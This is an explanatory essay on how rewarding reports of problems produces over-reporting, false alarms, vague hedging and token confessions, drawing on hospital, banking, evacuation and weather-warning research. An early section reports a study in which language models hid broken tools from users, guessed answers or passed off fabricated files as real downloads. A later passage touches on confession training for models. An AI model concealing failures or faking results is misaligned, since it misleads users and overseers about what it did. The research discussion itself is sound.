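# Over-reporting, false alarms and token confessions when reporting problems is rewarded

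## What goes wrong when reports of problems are rewarded

To report a problem is to tell someone with authority that something is or may be wrong, whether in one's own work or elsewhere. A nurse might report a wrong dose, a bank clerk a suspicious transfer, and a programmer a bug in her own code. Many organisations reward such reports with money, leniency or praise, and some AI developers now reward language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, for disclosing their own failures. They do so because bad news tends not to reach the people in charge without encouragement. But rewarding reports can also produce many that contain little useful information, and sometimes ones that are misleading.

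### Why bad news does not travel upward

Psychologists call the general reluctance to deliver bad news the "mum effect", and differences in rank appear to make it worse. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees, of whom 34 (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would label them negatively and that relationships they valued would suffer. They most often kept quiet about the performance of a colleague or superior. The sample was small and came from part-time MBA classes at one university, so the 85% is a poor guide to workforces in general. The fear is easier to believe, because several older studies the paper reviews also found that subordinates toned down bad news for their superiors.

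Trained AI systems withhold bad news too, though probably for other reasons. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 language models broken tools and asked them to handle files for a user. In one set of tasks, the model had to answer a question using an attached file that it could not open, and the honest response was to tell the user so. GPT-4.1 reported the failure most often, but still did not report it in 27.5% of cases. Kimi-k2 did not report it in 97.5%. Instead, the models guessed or simulated a plausible answer. In other tasks, some models wrote a fake file and passed it off as the download. Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition does not require intent. It applies whenever the final report makes a task look successful and the record of the model's actions shows that it failed.

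The percentages warrant some caution. GPT-5 scored the other models' output, and some instructions demanded a fixed format such as multiple choice, which leaves little room to admit anything. Strict formats made concealment much more frequent. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier.

Part of the explanation is probably how developers score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer would then score 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting doubt, so guessing scores better at any confidence above zero. Human ratings have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their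 ratings learn the same preference. These incentives explain well why models leave doubts about facts unspoken. They explain less directly why a model hides a broken tool, though guessing on a multiple-choice question about an unreadable file looks like the same habit.

### What a count of reports can show

The number of reports is a poor measure of success, even when silence is the problem. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies how organisations learn, found out why in the 1990s. She expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer drug errors. Trained investigators spent six months counting errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals, using patient charts, daily visits and confidential written reports, while staff answered a survey about their unit. The counts ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, according to Psych Safety's *Learning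 from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper. But units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates, with a rank correlation of .74.

Edmondson thought staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their mistakes. A nurse from one of the more punitive units, quoted in Harvard Magazine, said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." The correlation with coaching was .79 for errors that came to light only through voluntary reports. It was .31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts, which was too weak to be significant with eight units. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by openness and got the same order except for one unit.

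Edmondson studied only eight units, and she stressed that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors they detected. So she could not establish that open units are safer, and later work has not settled the question. In the review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, four of the six studies on medication errors linked better safety attitudes with fewer errors, the pattern Edmondson had first expected. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a 2025 review by Montgomery and colleagues, found a significant link between the two in only five of nine studies.

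National figures are also hard to interpret. Regulators in England have used hospitals' rates of incident reports to assess their safety, and Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) tested whether this is valid in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* In data for 2011, covering about 400,000 reports, a hospital's reporting rate had no significant association with its mortality or its patients' satisfaction. The rate was slightly higher where staff felt that the hospital encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and slightly lower where they felt that it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Both correlations are weak, so openness explains little of the variation in reporting rates. Howell and colleagues advise against using these rates to judge hospitals' safety.

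Reporting systems also collect reports when nothing went wrong. In *Patient safety incident capture resulting from incident reports*, Reznek, Kotkowski and colleagues (2015) followed 353 reports at an American emergency department through peer review, and the reviewers found a real safety incident behind 108 of them. A high count may therefore mean that much goes wrong, that people speak freely or that they report too readily. If every report earns a reward, people are rewarded for reporting too readily as well as for speaking freely.

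### Four ways for reports to fail

Every reporter has a *reporting threshold*, which is how probable a real problem must be before she reports it. *Over-reporting* happens when the threshold is so low that the extra reports take more of the reader's effort than their information justifies. Suppose a company pays software testers for each bug they file. One tester files forty reports about misaligned buttons and one about a payment that goes through twice, all in the same list.

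False alarms then lead people to ignore true reports as well. People whose smoke detector goes off whenever they make toast eventually take out the battery, so it can't warn them of a real fire. An *unheeded warning* is useless even if it is true. Even without false alarms, reports go unread where nobody has the time or the duty to act on them. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospitals had investigated few of the harm events in their own systems, and that even fewer had led to improvements.

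*Hedging that commits to nothing* keeps the reporter from ever being wrong. An engineer who ends every design review with "there may be issues with the load" can claim to have predicted any collapse, but the warning is too vague to help prevent one. Kalai and colleagues mention the extreme case in passing: a language model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. A developer who tried to stop a model from guessing by rewarding any expression of doubt could end up with a model much like that.

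A *token confession* is an admission of a small fault that earns credit for candor while a larger fault stays hidden. For example, a bookkeeper tells the auditor that he filed two receipts late, and the auditor, impressed by his frankness, never looks at the invoices he forged. Checking the bookkeeper's statement won't expose the forgery, because the statement is true. Somebody has to look for what he left out. When admission itself is rewarded, people may also be tempted to make *false confessions*, which are admissions of faults they don't have or didn't commit.

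### Honest error, self-protection and strategy

A nurse might report a correct dose as an error for several reasons. She may have misread the chart. She may have thought the dose was probably fine but wanted her concern on file in case the patient got worse. Or she may have filed the report because her ward earns a bonus for each one. Each case calls for a different response, but her manager can't tell from the form which one it is.

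Honest mistakes are common, even when people report on themselves. Emergency department clinicians filed 40 reports about care in which they had been directly involved, and reviewers found no incident in 22 of them. Reznek and colleagues suspect that emotion or a sense of responsibility after a bad outcome affected the clinicians' judgment. Failures to report can also be honest mistakes. In HHS OIG's study, staff had not considered 46% of the harm events that hospitals failed to record to be harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Training and clearer definitions are the natural remedies. Reznek and colleagues recommend training, and HHS OIG wants federal agencies to agree on what counts as harm.

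Neither will do much about *defensive reporting*, reporting or documenting mainly to protect oneself from later blame. The defensive reporter already suspects that there is no real problem to report. She will stop when she is no longer penalized for staying silent about a harmless matter, or when filing a needless report has some disadvantage for her. Self-protection also kept many of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed from speaking up. Whether it leads to silence or to excessive reporting depends on which of the two gets people into trouble.

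Strategic reporters choose what to report based on the reward, as the bookkeeper and the tester with his forty buttons did. Better definitions would only help them tailor their reports to the reward. Rewarding reports only after someone has confirmed them reduces the incentive to pad, and hidden faults require checks that don't depend on the reporter's own account.

The causes are harder to tell apart in a language model, because training can reinforce a behavior that earns reward even when there is nothing like a plan behind it. OpenAI has tried confession training, in which a model gives a separate account of its own failures and that account is rewarded only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) attributes most of the failed confessions to genuine confusion. If the developer's own diagnosis is right, clearer instructions should help more than closer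 monitoring.

### One fault more, 196 false alarms more

Suppose a team completes 1,000 tasks and 20 of them contain a real fault. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that have a real problem, is 2%. A careful reporter catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 10% of the sound tasks. She has 18 *hits*, or real faults reported, and 2 *misses*, or real faults not reported (false negatives). Since 980 tasks are sound, she also raises 98 *false alarms*, or reports of faults that do not exist (false positives). Her *recall*, the share of real faults that she reports, is 90%. Although she judges 90% of the tasks correctly, her *precision*, the share of her reports that are true, is only 18 out of 116, or 15.5%.

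A more eager colleague catches 95% of the faults and flags 30% of the sound tasks.

| | Careful reporter | Eager reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 18 | 19 |
| Misses | 2 | 1 |
| False alarms | 98 | 294 |
| Reports filed | 116 | 313 |
| Recall | 90% | 95% |
| Precision | 15.5% | 6.1% |

The eager reporter finds one more fault but raises 196 more false alarms. Only one of his 197 extra reports is correct, a precision of about 0.5%, so his average precision of 6.1% makes the extra reports look more accurate than they are.

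The false alarms are worth accepting only if missing the fault would do more harm than making 196 wasted checks. (The same comparison, applied to a single doubtful case, gives the best reporting threshold.) If each check takes 15 minutes, the 196 false alarms use up 49 hours, which is absurd for a spelling mistake in an internal memo but reasonable for a fault that could poison a patient. Somebody also has to read all 313 reports. A reader who has time for only 116, and picks them at random from the eager reporter's pile, will find about 7 faults on average, compared with 18 in the careful reporter's 116.

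Precision depends on the base rate of faults as well as on the reporters. If 200 of the 1,000 tasks were faulty, the careful reporter's precision would be 69%, and her eager colleague would raise 16 extra false alarms for each extra fault found. Precision figures therefore can't be compared between places with different base rates. A team that starts producing fewer faulty tasks should expect the precision of its reports to fall, even if its reporters are as good as before at telling faulty tasks from sound ones.

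In practice, precision is easier to measure than recall because the reports are available to check. The emergency department's precision was 31%. Reznek and colleagues would like higher precision from clinical staff, but not perfect precision, which would probably mean that real incidents were going unreported. Measuring recall requires a count of problems from another source. The inspector general had a count from its own earlier investigation and asked hospitals about 266 of those harm events. The hospitals' systems had no record of 49%, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%, so recall was between 35% and 51%. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals reported only five of the 15 recorded events that federal or state rules required them to report to outside authorities. Where no independent count exists,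 testers can plant a known problem, called a *seeded fault*, and see whether anyone reports it. Guo and colleagues in effect did this with their broken tools.

Evidence on how rewards affect these numbers comes from theory, experiments with people, experiments on language models, and the records of organisations that require or pay for reports. In the experiments, researchers can plant faults and count how many are missed. The organisations' records cover real stakes over many years, but they seldom show which problems went unreported.

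## What theory predicts about reporters who are paid, punished or pardoned

Economists mostly model reporting by writing down what a reporter gains and loses by speaking, working out what a self-interested person would do, and then asking what the reader can still learn from the reports. These models are simple, but specific enough to show which payments produce which failures, and under what assumptions.

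### When it pays to speak

Suppose a reporter believes with probability p that a problem exists. She earns R for a report that turns out to be true and loses C for one that turns out to be false. If she stays silent about a real problem, she pays a penalty L. Speaking is then worth pR − (1 − p)C to her on average, and silence is worth −pL. She reports when

p > C / (R + L + C)

The right-hand side is her reporting threshold. With C = 1, R = 1 and L = 0, the threshold is 0.5, so she reports when a problem is more likely than not. Raising the penalty for missed problems to L = 8 lowers the threshold to 0.1, so she reports even when the odds are almost nine to one against a problem.

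The reward R and the penalty L appear only as a sum, so increasing either by the same amount has the same effect. Raising the reward from 1 to 9 would have had the same effect as the penalty of 8. The eager and careful reporters compared earlier could be equally good judges who face different payments.

If C = 0, the threshold is zero and she reports everything that has any chance of being a problem. A promise never to hold a mistaken report against anyone brings C close to zero. There is good reason to make such promises, because a high C keeps people quiet. If she expects the boss's annoyance at a false alarm to be ten times as large as the credit for a correct report (C = 10, R = 1, L = 0), she has to be 91% sure before she speaks. The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had a C of this kind, because they feared that others would label them negatively.

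The best threshold depends on the reader's costs. If a check costs her 1 and a missed problem costs her 20, she wants to hear about any problem with a probability above 5%, which she can get by setting C = 1 and R + L = 19. If a missed problem costs only 5, she wants a threshold of 20%, so R + L should be 4. Multiplying all the payments by ten doesn't change the threshold, so a large reward does no harm unless the reporter has little to lose from a false report.

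The formula assumes that the reporter knows p, cares only about her average payoff and can say only yes or no, and that somebody eventually finds out whether she was right. If she could say "10%", readers could apply their own thresholds. Proper scoring rules suit that case because they reward honest statements of probability.

### A bank that reports everything

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, who can fine them heavily for failing to do so. AmSouth Bank had to pay $50 million. Nobody fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer. One false report named Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, as a possible money launderer. In the formula, L is very large and C is zero. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts argues that high fines can make reports worthless.

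In his model, the bank can monitor a transaction, at a cost, and form an impression of whether it is laundering, which is usually right but never certain. The authority can establish the truth by investigating, but investigating every transaction thoroughly is too expensive. It sees only whether the bank filed a report. The report is too short to convey how suspicious the bank was, and nobody can reconstruct the bank's impression afterwards. If the authority discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

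The authority needs the bank's judgement as well as its data. It already receives automatic reports of cash transactions above $10,000, but launderers avoid these by splitting their deposits into smaller ones. The bank can also tell the authority which transactions look suspicious, but only if it leaves the others out of its reports.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since Takáts works in symbols. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering and the bank's impression is right 90% of the time. Monitoring then makes the bank suspicious of 180 transactions, of which 90 are laundering. Only 10 of the other 820 are. In the model, the authority's best level of effort on a case rises in proportion to its suspicion. Suppose that when the bank reports only the 180, the authority uncovers the truth in 50% of the reported cases and 1.2% of the unreported ones. It then catches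 45 launderers. If the bank reports all 1,000, the authority still knows only that 10% of transactions are laundering, so it uncovers the truth in 10% of cases and catches 10 launderers.

The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Suppose the bank pays 1 to file a report and 1 to monitor a transaction. It will leave an unsuspicious transaction unreported only if the expected fine is smaller than the cost of filing. There is a 1.2% chance that the transaction is laundering, and then a 1.2% chance that the authority finds out, so the fine has to be below about 6,700. But the bank will monitor only if the fine is above about 1,075. Monitoring lets it report the 9% of transactions that are laundering and look like it, each of which would otherwise carry a 1.2% risk of a fine. A smaller fine wouldn't justify the cost of monitoring plus the average of 0.18 per transaction for filing.

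| Fine | What the bank does | Launderers caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neither monitors nor reports | 10 |
| About 1,075 to 6,700 | Monitors and reports the 180 suspicious transactions | 45 |
| Above 6,700 | Monitors and reports all 1,000 | 10 |

Takáts calls this rise and fall the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve relating tax rates to revenue. Very high fines are worse than none, because the bank spends money on monitoring and filing and the authority learns nothing from the reports. The standard economic case for very high fines, which goes back to Gary Becker, is that they deter criminals, but the banks in this model are honest informants, and a higher fine only makes them less selective about what they report.

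The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. If the harm rises by 50%, the authority investigates 50% harder, which makes it riskier for the bank to leave anything out. The upper limit on the fine drops to about 4,500, so a fine of 5,000, which used to work, now makes the bank report everything. Takáts thinks the higher fines that followed the Patriot Act may have been this kind of mistake.

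### Lower fines, or a charge for each report

Besides lower fines, Takáts suggests periods in which banks with a good reporting record face no fines. He also wants banks to pay a fee for each report, because cheap filing contributes to over-reporting. If software cut the cost of filing from 1 to 0.1 in the example, no fine would work, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything. A fee of 0.05 would make selective reporting possible again. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to make each extra report cost something.

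A fee f on every report also avoids a practical difficulty with C, which can be imposed only if somebody establishes that the report was false. That is often impossible when the report only expresses a suspicion. The fee raises the threshold to (C + f)/(R + L + C). With C = 0, R = 1 and L = 8, a fee of 1 raises it from zero to 0.11. But reporters pay the same fee for true reports, and a fee larger than R + L would silence everyone.

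How far this applies to other kinds of reporting depends mostly on the model's assumption that reports are short. If the bank could attach a reliable grade of suspicion, the authority would start with the most suspicious reports, and the weak ones would waste only the effort of filing them. The same is true if the authority has its own easy way of sorting reports. The drop from 45 to 10 is so abrupt because the bank in the model is either suspicious or not. With finer degrees of suspicion, reports would lose their value gradually.

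The model does not imply that pressure always makes reports worse. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. This result is compatible with the banks still being below the upper limit.

Takáts suspects that the same thing happens wherever people face penalties only for omissions. Manufacturers who fear lawsuits list every hazard they can think of, and customers stop reading the warnings. He also cites a finding that the average annual report of a Fortune 500 company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000, but this is weaker evidence because the companies presumably became more complicated too.

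### Reports compete for the reader's time

The authority in Takáts's model can always investigate more if it is worth the money, but many people who read reports have a fixed number of hours. Suppose ten teams each send ten reports a month to one safety officer, who can check 100. Half of each team's reports are true, so she finds 50 problems. Now one team adds ten weak reports, of which one is true. The officer cannot tell the weak reports from the rest, so she checks 100 of the 110 at random and finds about 46 problems.

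The team that padded its list does slightly better, because she finds 5.5 of its problems on average instead of 5. She finds about four fewer problems across the other nine teams. If all ten teams pad their lists, she finds only 30 problems, three per team. Every team would prefer that nobody padded, but a team that stopped on its own would do worse still. Takáts's fee would charge each team for some of the harm it does to the others.

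Too many reports also weaken the penalty for false ones. If the officer checks only a share v of the reports, a reporter receives the reward R or the penalty C only that often. An unreported problem can still come to light, through an accident for example, and she then bears the full loss L. Her threshold for reporting becomes vC/(vR + vC + L). With C = R = 1 and L = 8, it is 0.1 when the officer checks everything, 0.06 when she checks half and 0.03 when she checks a quarter. The lower threshold leads to more reports, which further reduce the share the officer can check.

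With L = 0, v cancels out, so the threshold stays at 0.5 however far behind the officer falls. So although rewards and fines for silence have the same effect when the officer checks every report, fines are more likely to cause runaway over-reporting when she can't.

### When people stop obeying warnings

People may also ignore warnings even when they have plenty of time to read them. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models an authority that has a threat detector of known accuracy and can order a worker to leave a building. The worker sees only whether the authority has given an order.

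Problems arise when the two disagree about how much safety is worth. Suppose the authority wants the worker to leave even after the detector shows nothing, because detectors can be wrong. The worker would leave if he knew the detector had shown a threat, and stay if he knew it had not. If he always obeyed, the authority would order an evacuation every time, and the order would carry no information. If he never obeyed, the authority would not bother to give orders. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the authority always gives the order after a threat signal and sometimes after an all-clear, and the worker obeys only some of the orders.

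In Rigos and colleagues' example, a threat occurs 0.05% of the time and a disaster costs $1.5 million. The authority loses $100 when the worker leaves and $20 for giving the order. They put the worker's cost of leaving at $200 and report that he obeys only some of the time when the detector is 80% accurate. But at $200 he would always obey, because leaving would save him about $740 in expected harm even if the order carried no information.

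The mechanism does work if leaving costs the worker $1,000. With an 80% accurate detector, he obeys only 23% of orders, and the authority orders an evacuation about 60% of the time when the detector shows no threat. With 90% accuracy, an all-clear is reliable enough for the authority to accept it. The worker then knows that an order means the detector has signaled a threat, so he always obeys.

Making orders more expensive has the same effect. If each one costs the authority $90 instead of $20, it stops giving orders after an all-clear, much as a fee stops a bank from reporting transactions it doesn't suspect. Rigos and colleagues prefer better detectors, because the extra $70 has no benefit besides credibility. They also advise authorities to announce evacuation drills, since unannounced drills make real orders less credible.

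The worker in this model ignores orders because he has worked out how readily the authority gives them, not because he is tired of alarms. To work this out, he must know the detector's accuracy and the authority's costs. He also has no evidence of his own, such as the smell of smoke. The game covers a single decision, so it can't show how trust declines over a series of false alarms.

Both models assume that senders want people to believe their warnings, but some senders don't. Laufer and Grupen (2022), in *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing*, analysed 5,164 call logs from VOICE, a controversial US immigration hotline, and found what looked like coordinated spam. Callers reported UFOs, played music or stayed silent to waste the operators' time. They wanted to make the hotline useless, so losing credibility would not have deterred them.

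### The price of admitting a fault

The reporters so far had no personal stake in the problem. When the fault is the reporter's own, admitting it costs her K, in blame or lost pay for example. If she hides it, an auditor finds it with probability d, and she then loses F. Admitting it may also earn her an extra reward s, such as leniency or credit for candor. She admits the fault when

s + dF > K

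With K = 10, F = 30 and d = 0.2, her expected penalty for hiding the fault is 6, which is less than K, so she hides it if s = 0. A reward of s = 5 raises the left-hand side to 11, and she admits it. But if she can first make a token confession to something trivial, the auditor trusts her more and d falls to 0.1. Her expected penalty for hiding the serious fault then drops to 3 and the left-hand side to 8, so she hides it despite the reward.

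Admitting only the trivial fault is even more attractive if that admission also earns the reward. If the admission carries no penalty, she gains 5 and expects to lose 3, for a total of 2. Admitting the serious fault would leave her with 5 − 10 = −5. Increasing the reward for all admissions doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to both options. With equal rewards, she would do better to admit the serious fault only if the auditor had a better than one-in-three chance of finding it after hearing about the trivial one.

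The organisation could instead pay nothing for trivial admissions and more for serious ones. A token confession leaves her 3 worse off on average, so she would prefer the serious admission only if its reward exceeded 7. The reward also has to stay below 10 unless somebody checks whether the confession is true, because above 10 it would exceed the harm from the blame, and a person who did nothing wrong could profit by confessing.

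In general, the reward has to lie between K − dF and K, where d is the chance of discovery after a token confession. If that chance is zero, no reward works, because any reward large enough to get real faults reported will also get invented ones reported.

The condition assumes that K is substantial. OpenAI argues that admitting a fault is easier for a language model than lying about it, which would mean that K is low. The condition also assumes that the auditor checks less closely after a small admission. That can be reasonable if most people who admit small faults have nothing worse to hide, and the token confessor benefits from looking like them. If token confessions became common, a sensible auditor would no longer check less closely after small admissions, and token confessions would stop working.

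### Why silence should reveal the worst

A suspicious enough auditor could treat anything left out of a report as an admission of a problem. Economists showed around 1980 that such suspicion can lead to full disclosure. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot lie about them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

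Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate the logic with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students above 3.8 disclose theirs. An employer will assume that the others average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by disclosing. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 disclose too. This continues until no student gains by staying silent, a process economists call unravelling.

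Unravelling depends on the employer knowing that every student has grades to disclose. Milgrom makes this assumption explicit by letting his buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the assumption. In Dye's model, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can keep quiet and be mistaken for them.

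A few uninformed people are enough to let others hide bad news. If 20% of the students have no grades to show, the equation in Smith's notes gives a cut-off of about 2.62, and students with grades below that stay silent. Even if only 5% have none, the worst 18% of the students with grades can hide among them.

With faults, innocent silence is far more common than that. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, 980 had no fault to report, so a reader who took every silence as a sign of guilt would nearly always be wrong. Where the tester has seeded a fault, the tester knows, as Milgrom's buyer does, that there was something to report.

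Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, so the salesman shows him the most favorable ones. By the same logic, someone filling in a form with room for three weaknesses will list their three mildest. The reader can infer that the others are no milder, but not what they are.

In the admission formula, a heavier penalty for concealment (a larger F) makes people more likely to confess. But Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, found that higher damages lead to less disclosure over a wide range of conditions. In his model, a seller who is caught withholding bad news has to compensate the buyer in proportion to the amount the buyer overpaid. Because buyers might receive this compensation, they offer more for an asset that the seller has said nothing about, which makes silence more profitable. The effect depends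 on the damages going to the buyer, since a fixed fine paid to the state would not raise the price that buyers offer.

Real managers disclose bad news more often than such models can explain. Smith points out that the models assume managers care only about the short-term share price. Managers may also want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late.

### Paying only for what is easy to count

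Reporters also decide how hard to look for problems. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) is about people who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Strong incentive pay for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest, so a weaker incentive, or even a flat salary, can produce better work overall.

Takáts applies this to banks, which have to monitor transactions as well as report them. A single fine for missed laundering may not be able to produce the right amount of both. If the authority also charges a fee per report, it can use the fine to encourage monitoring and the fee to discourage indiscriminate reporting.

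The number of reports is easy to measure, unlike the care behind them or the faults they leave out. Suppose an inspector earns the same amount for every defect she logs. She can log a scratch in ten minutes, while tracing an intermittent brake failure takes her eight-hour day. She would have to earn 48 times as much for the brake failure as for a scratch to make it worth her time. People rewarded for the number of faults they admit can similarly earn more by making token confessions.

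The conflict is weaker when effort on the unmeasured task also improves the measured one. If the inspector earns money only for confirmed defects, careful checking raises her pay, though she still has a reason to prefer scratches. The conflict is also weaker when people care about the work itself. A nurse who worries about her patients will look for wrong doses without a bonus, and a bonus for each report could give her a reason to spend more time on forms and less on looking.

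## Experiments with people: ignored alarms and partial confessions

Real people rarely know as much about an authority as the worker in the evacuation model does, so they have to judge a source of warnings by its record. Researchers have studied how people do this with alarms in the laboratory and weather warnings outside it. Other experiments study the speaker, and what people admit when they have cheated or have a reason to mislead.

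### Alarms in the laboratory

To study false alarms, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and later threatened them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were generally weaker the second time. So a single false alarm can make a later warning less frightening, although a person who is less frightened may still act on it.

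In 1995, James Bliss and his colleagues had people work on a demanding task while alarms sounded, and decide each time whether to respond. About nine in ten participants responded roughly as often as the alarms were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. Most of the others responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

This kind of matching is a poor strategy when the alarms all sound alike. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and someone answers 25 at random. She catches about 6 of the real problems and misses 19. She should answer every alarm if missing a problem is 20 times as bad as making a check, and none if it is only twice as bad. Matching makes more sense if she can tell which alarms are more likely to be true, or if she wants to track whether they are becoming more reliable.

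False alarms can also make people doubt a system when it is silent. In 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their performance more than one prone to misses. The false alarms made students less willing to act on an alert and less willing to assume that all was well when there was none. Misses seemed to affect only their trust in the aid's silence. If the same is true of written reports, a manager who receives many false reports from a team may also start rechecking work the team did not flag, which would add to the time lost checking the false reports.

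### Tornado and flood warnings

Weather warnings have much higher stakes, but the evidence about them is mixed. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, summarise research on both sides. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed a disaster database in 2009 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. However, nobody assigned false alarms to these areas at random, and a statistical analysis can adjust for other differences between the areas only if it has data on them.

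Surveys get closer to individual decisions. In 2017, Jauernic and van den Broeke asked 640 undergraduates about tornado warnings. The odds that a student would take shelter fell by nearly 1% for each additional percentage point of warnings the student believed were false. If this held across the whole range, a student who believed that 75% of warnings were false would have about 40% lower odds of sheltering than one who believed that 25% were. That would reduce an even chance of sheltering to about 38%, a substantial drop but far from the complete loss of trust in the fable. The students' answers may also not match what they do when a siren sounds.

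Other studies found almost no sign that false alarms make people ignore warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide, from a series of forecasts, whether to treat a town's roads with salt brine to prevent ice. False alarms affected these decisions so little that the researchers saw no evidence that reducing them would significantly increase compliance. In an online survey, Lim and colleagues (2019) found no significant relationship between the actual share of false alarms and people's responses. People who thought false alarms were common took more protective action, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect.

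In a large telephone survey by Trainor and colleagues (2015), people responded less to tornado warnings where the actual share of false alarms was higher, but their response was not significantly related to their own impression of that share. The actual share didn't predict their impression either. So if false alarms did reduce people's responses, it was apparently not because people kept an accurate count and adjusted.

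### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the meaning of "false alarm". Trainor and colleagues found that the public defines the term in widely different ways. Suppose a tornado misses a warned town by five miles. The forecaster may record the warning as false, while a resident who sees the damage on the news thinks the town had a lucky escape. An authority that explains such near misses may therefore keep people's trust despite a high recorded rate of false alarms. Lim's odd result could also be explained if people who remember many false alarms live in places with many storms and take the weather more seriously.

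The burden of responding matters too, as it did for the worker in Rigos and colleagues' model. Spending ten minutes in a basement takes little effort, so even a warning that is usually false can be worth obeying. Evacuating a family for two days is much more disruptive, so a finding that false alarms have little effect on whether people go to the basement may not apply to evacuation.

Alarms can also be much more frequent in the laboratory. A participant may hear dozens in an hour and quickly learn which were false, while a household may receive a few tornado warnings a year, with other news and storms in between. A single cancelled threat changed how afraid Breznitz's volunteers were, but fear may fade more readily than the habit of taking shelter.

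How often real disasters happen could also matter. Sawada and colleagues built a simulation in which trust in flood warnings rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a missed flood. A town's preparedness depends half on this trust and half on its memory of past floods. In one run, repeated false alarms over about ten years lowered trust so much that a severe flood twelve years later, which the authorities had correctly warned of, did more damage than in a version of the model without trust.

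Trust in forecasters made little difference in simulated towns with frequent floods. Their residents remembered earlier floods, and forecasters had many chances to regain trust. Trust mattered more where high levees made floods rare. The simulation assumes that false alarms reduce trust, so it can't be evidence that they do. But it suggests how people with the same reaction to false alarms could behave very differently depending on how often their town floods.

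Lost trust also affects where the threshold for reporting should be set. When responding cost nothing and trust was left out of the simulation, the authority did best by warning at the slightest risk. When trust was included, it did better by withholding the weakest warnings, because each false alarm made later floods more damaging. A manager who sets a threshold by comparing the cost of one check with the cost of one missed fault leaves out this later harm. The size of that harm in practice is unclear because the studies of real warnings disagree so much.

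### Confessing to part of it

The research on alarms mostly concerns sources with nothing to hide. Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014), in *I cheated, but only a little*, instead let participants earn money by overstating how many coin tosses they had predicted correctly, and later gave them a chance to confess. Someone who had predicted 5 of 10 tosses but claimed 10 could admit to 5, stick to 10, or say that the true number was 8. Many people chose a partial confession like the last one, especially those who had cheated as much as they could.

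Partial confessions also gained people some credibility. According to Medical Xpress (2014), participants were most likely to believe a full confession, less likely to believe a partial one, and least likely to believe someone who confessed nothing. That fits the theory of token confessions, in which a small admission makes the auditor less likely to find the rest. But a reduced claim can also be more believable in itself. The chance of correctly guessing ten coin tosses out of ten is about 1 in 1,000, while the chance of guessing at least eight is about 1 in 18. An observer might therefore believe the woman who now says eight even if her candor makes no impression.

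A partial confession admits part of the main offence, while a token confession admits only a separate, minor one. The woman who admits to a score of 8 has told the auditor that her score was false, and the auditor can check the rest of it. The bookkeeper who admits to filing two receipts late has said nothing about his forged invoices. His admission may therefore be safer for him than hers is for her, but Peer and colleagues' results on credibility don't show whether this is true. A company that reports its own environmental violations can make either kind of admission.

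Partial confessors gained credibility but felt guiltier than people who confessed fully, which Peer attributed to their not taking complete responsibility. This does not prove that a partial confession causes guilt, because people chose how much to admit. Those who cheated most were especially likely to confess in part, and they may have had more to feel guilty about. Even if the effect is real, it will deter people only if they expect it, and Peer and colleagues found that people did not.

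### Disclosures that made advice worse

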